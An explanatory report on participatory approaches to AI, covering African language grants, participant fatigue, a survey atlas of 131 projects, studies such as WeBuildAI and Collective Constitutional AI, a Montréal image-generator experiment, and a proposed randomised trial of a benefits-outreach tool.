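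A larger programme, LINGUA Africa, followed in May with Gates, Google and Microsoft as partners. It offered grants of up to $250,000 and drew more than 800 applications from 64 countries, according to Brittle Paper's *Masakhane Names 26 Grantees for LINGUA Africa* (2026). The Hub chose 26, about 3%, and announced them at the Deep Learning Indaba in Lagos in August. If every project received the maximum, the grants would total $6.5 million. The projects cover languages, dialects and sign languages used by more than 500 million people, according to Whitehead's *LINGUA Africa Funds 26 Projects Covering 50+ African Languages* (2026).

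The money can be used to pay people for work that volunteers used to do, but it also changes who decides. In 2020 a Dendi speaker could put her language on the list by doing the work. She presumably still can, but to get a grant she has to persuade the Hub. Kathleen Siminyu, who co-wrote the 2020 study, chairs the foundation's board, and Chenai Chair, who previously led African language projects at Mozilla, directs the Hub. So people with long experience in the field run both, but it is unclear how the foundation chooses its board and whether members of the wider network can replace it. The Hub's finance staff also have to meet donors' requirements.

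Donors may themselves benefit from the results. According to the Masakhane African Languages Hub's *Announcement Successful Applicants*, the programme supports "open language resources". These are available to Google and Microsoft as well as to a start-up in Lagos. Uyi Stewart of the nonprofit Data.org told Cheney that without more trained Africans, large technology companies would be the main users of such datasets.

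Chair raises similar concerns in AI Now Institute's *Linguistic Diversity* (2026). She says that companies seeking new markets are driving the rush for language data, and that the small groups who did the early work may be unable to get a visa or pay for a flight to the meetings where others make decisions. She has also seen young people who wanted to digitise their language while their elders refused. She thinks a project should record a refusal and accept that the work will not happen. She has no settled answer on who owns a language or can give permission, but suggests involving official language councils. A network makes this harder, because speakers in one country might agree while speakers of the same language across the border refuse.

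### Fatigue and unpaid work

Studies that measure fatigue among people who take part in AI projects are hard to find, but there is more evidence of the conditions that produce it. Masakhane's evaluators, like Queer in AI's overstretched organisers, were volunteers, and they often asked family or friends to help them choose the right translation. Pandey and Saxena cite Lupetti and Zaga's *Participatory AI Justice in HCI* for the finding that genuine participation relies on people giving their own time, money and emotional effort.

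Organisers also tend to return to the groups they already know. The three disability organisations that wrote their own licences had already helped the same research programme develop a prototype data platform. They were paid, but each relied on one project lead to find the photographs, deal with the researchers and help members form a view on AI. More money would not have quickly replaced a lead who fell ill. Queer in AI's organisers have likewise helped to run or study a workshop on bias bounties, an audit and a workshop on algorithmic harm, as well as running their own programmes.

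Paying participants is fair and lets people take part who could not afford to do so for free, but it doesn't create more people with the right experience. Developers could reduce the demand on them by sharing results. In the invented example, the ten companies could ask each community to write one set of criteria, then come back only when a model's behaviour had changed significantly. They could also pay an organisation's running costs instead of a fee for each session, so that it could hire a second person. The organisation would then depend more on the companies it was judging, unless an independent fund handled the money.

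Participation can exhaust people for reasons that have little to do with the hours it takes. Pandey and Saxena blame the exhaustion of Tawana Petty, the Detroit campaigner, on officials who never responded to what she said. If they are right, people may find one long meeting less tiring than ten short ones if only the long one can stop a project. Developers who want to hear from more communities should therefore decide beforehand what they are willing to change, and should not consult people if they are unwilling to change anything.

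### Participation that stays local

Moats and Ganguly (2024), in *How Democratic is Open AI's Democratic Inputs Program?*, question whether participation has to scale. In 2023 OpenAI funded ten teams to design procedures for public input into generative AI. Moats and Ganguly interviewed some of the teams and drew on their own experience of running such exercises. They concluded that the programme was based on the assumptions that participation must be scalable, that it should concern a single model, and that it should produce abstract principles on which a representative public agrees. They would encourage other forms of participation, perhaps without technology companies in charge.

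Their argument is convincing for systems used to govern one place. A worldwide poll on fairness would have added little to what Amsterdam's welfare claimants could say about Smart Check. The three iwi discussing who should look after their synthetic voice do not need input from a thousand strangers. Local participants are also more likely to find out whether anyone acted on their advice, because they live with the system afterwards.

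But local control does not extend to the developer's decisions. Patients and staff can keep a transcription tool out of their hospital, but they cannot decide whose recordings the company used to train it. A reporter acting alone has just as little influence over a model trained on her articles. Suresh and colleagues suggest that journalists and publishers could license their articles together and demand payment, working through an organisation such as the NewsGuild, an American media union. The group would need enough material that losing it would matter to the developer, but it would not have to represent everyone the model affects.

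## Evidence on the effects of participation

For participation to benefit the people a system affects, people have to take part, someone has to record what they say, a decision has to change, and the system has to change in a way that helps. Evidence that one step happened is only weak evidence that the next did. For example, Amsterdam dropped variables such as age from Smart Check on the Participation Council's advice, but nobody showed that this helped claimants.

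| Step | What would show it | How strong the evidence usually is |
|---|---|---|
| People took part | Records of who came and who stayed away | Strong on numbers, weaker on who was missing |
| Someone recorded their input | Votes, transcripts or notes that participants can check | Fairly strong in research projects, uneven in public bodies |
| A decision changed | A dated decision, and a reason to think it would otherwise have gone differently | Mixed |
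| The system changed | A comparison of the system before and after | Good in some research projects, rare for released products |
| People were better off | Results for affected people with and without participation | Very weak |

It is often hard to show that participants changed a decision, because officials may have had other reasons for it. Allegheny County, for example, had other reasons for leaving race out of its screening tool. Oakland law requires a review of surveillance technology, but Pandey and Saxena identified no purchase that the council had rejected.

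Changes to a system are easier to document than benefits to people. The Living Library's *Co-designing algorithms for governance* summarises a study of software for managing supplies in refugee camps. Knowledge from the field changed the algorithm at several stages, including the choice of data, and users could understand the estimates it produced. It was still unclear whether the camps received better service.

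### The atlas of 131 projects

Mushkani's atlas surveys who takes part in AI projects and when. He began with 95 projects that Maria Isabel Magaña and Katie Shilton had reviewed, then added others through keyword searches, links from known organisations and targeted searches. Each project had to have an AI system and a documented way for affected people, their representatives or front-line workers to influence decisions about it.

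The United States has 35 of the projects in the atlas, Britain 16, Canada 13 and Kenya 7. Together they account for 54% of the projects. Africa has 16 in total, Asia 11, Latin America 7 and Oceania 5. The next table shows the stages at which people took part, and a project can appear at more than one.

| Stage | Projects | Share of 131 |
|---|---|---|
| Problem formulation | 85 | 65% |
| Governance | 72 | 55% |
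| Evaluation | 57 | 44% |
| Data collection | 37 | 28% |
| Deployment | 33 | 25% |
| Design | 24 | 18% |
| Model training | 16 | 12% |
| Model development | 9 | 7% |

The low numbers for training and development fit Delgado and colleagues' finding that few research projects let participants influence the model itself. But the atlas cannot show how common participation is among AI projects, because nobody knows how many projects the searches missed. Mushkani searched mainly in English and German, and a project with a communications team or a legal duty to publish is easier to find than a local group without a website.

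Mushkani's selection criteria also affect the results. He excluded projects that tested a product on users without letting them influence decisions, which left out some of the weakest forms of participation. The atlas contains 39 community-led projects and only 6 public consultations, whereas Delgado and colleagues found that most research projects gave participants little power.

The atlas also cannot show how often participation succeeds. Mushkani gave 98 projects his top evidence grade, which describes a project's documentation rather than its benefits. He marked 79 projects as active and found an end year for only 29. An organisation that stopped operating without a formal announcement, as Driver's Seat seems to have done, could look active for years.

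### WeBuildAI and surplus food

Few studies have compared a participatory system's results with those of an alternative. An early example is *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019), a study conducted with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers deliver surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations such as food pantries. Staff matched donations with recipients by hand, and 20% of the recipient organisations got 70% of the donations.

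Over a year, the researchers helped staff, donors, volunteers and recipient organisations build an algorithm to recommend matches:

1. Each participant chose between pairs of possible recipients that differed in features such as distance and local poverty. Software used the answers to build a model of her priorities. She could also write scoring rules herself, then pick whichever model suited her views better.
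2. For every donation, all 23 participants' models ranked the possible recipients. If there were 10, a model gave 9 points to its first choice, 8 to its second and none to its last.
3. The software added up the points and showed the 12 highest-scoring recipients to a member of staff, who made the final choice.

Participants helped set unequal weights for the models' votes. The charity's three staff received 46% of the total, or about 15 votes out of 100 each, compared with an average of 2.7 for everyone else.

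Lee and colleagues tested the algorithm on records of 1,760 past donations. They measured inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 if every organisation gets the same number of donations and 100 if one organisation gets them all. The index was 68 under human dispatchers, 42 under the algorithm and 32 under random selection. The half of organisations that received least got about 20% of donations under the algorithm, up from 5%. The algorithm also sent donations to poorer areas, and the median distance fell from 6.15 miles to 5.5.

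The algorithm performed well, but these results do not show that participation was the cause. The dispatchers tended to choose organisations they remembered from recent donations, a habit almost any algorithm would avoid. A fairer test would have compared the algorithm with the same software using weights set by an expert. The results also came from a simulation, in which volunteers could not decline long drives and pantries could not refuse food. A field test was planned but had not yet taken place.

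The study tested participation by people who run, supply and help a food charity, but not by the pantries' clients. Lee and colleagues lacked contact details for the clients and thought the clients knew too little about how the service worked, so pantry staff spoke for them. All but one of the participants were white, and the average household income among those who reported it was $65,700.

Participation did produce useful information. One member of staff discovered that volunteers cared less about driving time than she had assumed. Another prioritised poverty when writing rules but travel time when comparing particular organisations. Participants' stated preferences can therefore depend on how researchers ask, so an algorithm built from one set of answers may not match the other.

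### Collective Constitutional AI

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports a better-controlled comparison. Anthropic trains its models to follow a "constitution", a written list of principles. The researchers, from Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, trained one model on principles from the American public and another on the company's own. They used the same data, settings and random seed for both.

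The public principles came from 1,002 adults who matched the US population by age, gender, income and region. The survey company could not track race. The researchers screened out people who were unfamiliar with generative AI and did not set out to recruit marginalised people.

They cast 38,252 votes on 275 statements. Software sorted the voters into two groups with similar opinions and scored each statement:

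consensus = share of group A that agreed × share of group B that agreed

A statement scored 0.72, just below the cut-off of 0.723, if 90% of one group and 80% of the other agreed with it. A statement with 99% support in one group and 50% in the other would score 0.495. The scoring stopped the larger group from outvoting the smaller one, but it did not protect a minority spread across both groups, as blind people might be. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule. The majority did support at least one minority interest. The public constitution, unlike the company's, asked for answers suited to people with disabilities.

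The public model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a test for stereotyped answers, with a comparatively large improvement on disability. The other differences were small:

| Measure | Public principles | Company principles |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, correct answers | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics, correct answers | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness rating | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness rating | 0 | 22 |

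The ratings come from people who compared answers from two models at a time. A gap of 22 points means the higher-rated model would win about 53% of comparisons. Only the harmlessness gap was statistically significant, and barely so. The paper labels this measure "harmlessness" in one place and "harmfulness" in another, so it is not certain which model did better on it.

The public model was also 2 to 3 percentage points worse at reflecting Americans' political opinions, whether conservative or liberal. Huang and colleagues think this happened because the public had asked for impartiality, so the model more often declined to give an opinion.

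The study was carefully controlled, so the choice of principles probably affected the model. It can't show that public involvement made the principles better, because it compared only one public constitution with one company constitution. A company employee could have added the sentence about disability. The study also did not directly measure whether either model followed its constitution. The following year, *C3AI* (2025) described how far such models follow a specific principle as an open question. The researchers also did not test whether a disabled user, for instance, got more useful help.

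### An image generator tuned in Montréal

*LIVS* (Mushkani, Nayak and colleagues, 2025), a more recent comparison, did involve marginalised people. Thirty community organisations in Montréal, including LGBTQ+ and disability groups, helped researchers adapt an image generator used to picture public spaces. Participants proposed 634 ideas about what makes a space inclusive and reduced them to six criteria, such as safety and accessibility. Eighteen people then compared pairs of images, and the researchers trained the generator to favour the kind of image those eighteen preferred.

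When participants compared the adapted generator with the original, they often had no preference. Mushkani (2026), in *Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism*, reports these results for 2,100 comparisons:

- 52.4% were neutral, with a 95% confidence interval of 50.2% to 54.5%.
- 33.3% favoured the adapted generator, with an interval of 31.3% to 35.3%.
- The remaining 14.3% favoured the original.

Participants who expressed a preference chose the adapted version 70% of the time. It drew clearer walkways and more seating, but did not reliably include ramps, tactile paving or signs in several languages. Without a ramp, a wheelchair user who liked the walkway might still be unable to enter the building.

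The training method may explain some of the neutral answers. If a participant preferred the left image for safety and comfort but the right one for inclusivity, the researchers counted a win for the left image, which removed the disagreement between criteria from the training data. Some differences may also have been too subtle to see, and a still picture cannot show whether people feel welcome in a square.

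Most of the judges had helped to develop the criteria or had taken part in earlier sessions. Two people who joined later showed no clear preference for the adapted generator. Two people are too few to be sure, but the generator may suit those who shaped it better than it suits their neighbours. The study also needed another comparison, with a generator trained on the same number of judgements from architects or ordinary paid raters.

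Mushkani concludes that cities can use such pictures to start a discussion, but should not present them as evidence that residents support a plan.

### Communities, experts and automated judges

Some recent results suggest that belonging to a community is not enough to judge an AI system's answers about it. *Knowing Is Not Telling* (2026) tested how language models describe communities that live on both sides of a border. The researchers had planned to accept raters who either belonged to the community or had training in ethnology. They found that membership alone did not reliably predict whether someone knew the facts in the test, so they decided to require both.

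This is a narrow result. Raters checked answers against reference cards that the researchers had compiled, and someone who doesn't know a historical fact may still know which description is insulting. The result still suggests that developers should check what participants know about the task, instead of assuming that identity qualifies them for every task.

In other cases, users have information that nobody else can supply. *MonitrLLM* (2026) describes a browser extension that lets a community collect conversations with chatbots and add its own reports. In a pilot, those reports led to findings that the transcripts alone could not provide. For example, a transcript might show a plausible answer about housing benefit, but only the user would know that it had sent her to the wrong office.

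Automated judges could replace some routine rating. In *Density-Guided Response Optimization* (2026), language models compared pairs of responses written for particular communities, and three experts on each community judged a sample of 200 pairs. The models agreed with the majority of experts about 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If most of the roughly 44 disagreements concerned one small group, the models could be seriously misjudging responses for that group despite good overall agreement.

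None of this justifies removing people from decisions. A model that predicts a community's choices can save its members time, but it cannot consent or refuse on their behalf.

### What participants gain

A randomised experiment by Fulay (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, tested whether people accept a decision more readily when they can see the experiences behind other people's views. All 181 participants saw decisions that went against their stated preferences. Those who used an interactive display of other people's experiences rated the process as more legitimate and reported more trust.

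Because assignment was random, the display probably caused the difference. But a city could use the same display to make residents feel better about a decision they had no power to change, which would be participation-washing. A study that measures trust should therefore also record whether participants could influence the decision.

Evidence of practical benefits is harder to find. Queer in AI's grants helped applicants pay for tests and food, but this was direct aid, not the result of changing an AI system. *RelAItionship Building* (2025), a study of how AI projects recruit participants, asked practitioners how those participants had benefited. Practitioners may know what their team offered, but they are less able than participants to judge whether it was worth the participants' time.

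Participation may also prevent wasted work. *Participatory AI* reports that participants in Wikinsert, a Scandinavian project, rejected automation, so the developers avoided building unwanted features. It concludes that early participation lowers later costs. This is plausible, but the size of the saving is unknown because nobody built the rejected version.

### Why published results may look too good

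People who volunteer for a project often differ from those who don't. 412 Food Rescue recruited by email, and the researchers answered volunteers in the order they replied. Researchers in Montréal approached 100 organisations and worked with 30. *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems* (2026) warns that feedback can make inequality worse if it comes mainly from the most vocal or available people. For example, the people with the most to say about a scheduling algorithm may be night-shift workers who have little time to attend a workshop.

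Selective publication adds another bias. Suppose, as an invented example, that participation improves 30 of 100 systems, makes no difference to 50 and makes 20 worse. If researchers publish 80% of the improvements, 20% of the null results and 10% of the failures, readers will see 24 improvements, 10 null results and 2 failures. Two-thirds of the published studies will report an improvement, although participation improved fewer than one-third of the systems. Nobody has good figures for the actual proportions in participatory AI, but the Montréal study shows that researchers sometimes publish mixed results.

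Many studies also rely on what participants tell the people who ran the project. Lee and colleagues write that taking part increased every participant's trust in the algorithm and the charity, but they also describe a volunteer who trusted the charity less after she saw how little weight its staff gave to poverty. Only 15 of the 23 participants completed every individual session, and those who dropped out may have been less enthusiastic. Other studies lack a comparison. For example, nobody ran a conventional audit to compare with the Queer in AI audit.

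### A right that does not depend on results

*The Right to AI* (2025), a position paper that Mushkani co-wrote, calls for comparisons between participatory and non-participatory systems. It also treats participation as a right, and such comparisons cannot show whether people have that right. For example, a patient may refuse an operation that would probably help her, and citizens keep the vote even if a panel of economists would choose a better budget.

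Someone who defends participation as a right should look at whether people could change or stop a decision. Mushkani's proposal for cities follows this reasoning by giving residents authority at set points in a project and requiring that the city be able to pause or withdraw a system. An auditor could check whether the city had met these requirements without measuring whether its streets had improved.

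Results still matter to anyone who has to choose between methods or pay for them. They matter more when a decision affects people who take no part in making it, such as the children Allegheny's tool is meant to protect.

### A trial with people who miss out on benefits

A trial could use the tool Hans de Zwart suggested in Amsterdam, which would find people who are entitled to benefits but never apply. The welfare agency's records would show whether they later received the money, so the main result would not depend on anyone's opinion of the process.

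The agency would set up 36 small design teams with the same software, data and budget, and randomly assign 12 to each of these arrangements:

- **Experts only.** Developers and caseworkers make all the decisions and spend the money for participation on extra testing.
- **Consultation.** Eight claimants advise each team, but the developers and caseworkers decide.
- **Shared control.** Eight claimants must approve which records the tool uses, whom it contacts and what the message says. They can also refuse to use it.

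Each team's version would serve 500 randomly chosen low-income households that claim no benefits. The main measure would be the share of households that receive, within six months, a benefit they are entitled to. Having 12 teams for each arrangement would reduce the risk that one talented developer decides the result, which is the problem with comparing one public constitution with one company constitution.

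Suppose that 20% of households received a benefit under consultation and 25% under shared control. Suppose also that versions built under the same arrangement typically differed from each other by 3 percentage points. The standard error of the difference would be:

√[(0.03² + 0.20 × 0.80 ÷ 500) ÷ 12 + (0.03² + 0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 500) ÷ 12] ≈ 0.014

This is 1.4 percentage points, so the trial would have roughly a nine in ten chance of detecting the 5-point difference but would probably miss a 2-point difference. If each claimant worked 20 hours at $25 an hour, pay for the 24 panels would total $96,000. The agency would also need to cover childcare, travel and the developers' time.

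Independent researchers should publish their plan before the trial and publish the results whatever they are. They should also count misleading messages, complaints and demands to repay money, and months later ask the claimants on the panels whether the work was worth it. To find out who is missing from the panels, they could draw members at random from the agency's records and compare those who accept with those who decline.

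If a panel refused to use the tool, its 500 households would get the agency's ordinary service and stay in the analysis. Otherwise the researchers would drop the versions that claimants trusted least, which would make shared control look better or worse than it was.

The trial would not test community leadership, because the agency would have chosen the problem. Claimants who cared more about late payments could not make those the priority. The agency would also have to sign away its power to overrule the shared-control panels before they met, because if it could cancel a panel's veto, the panel would only be consulted.
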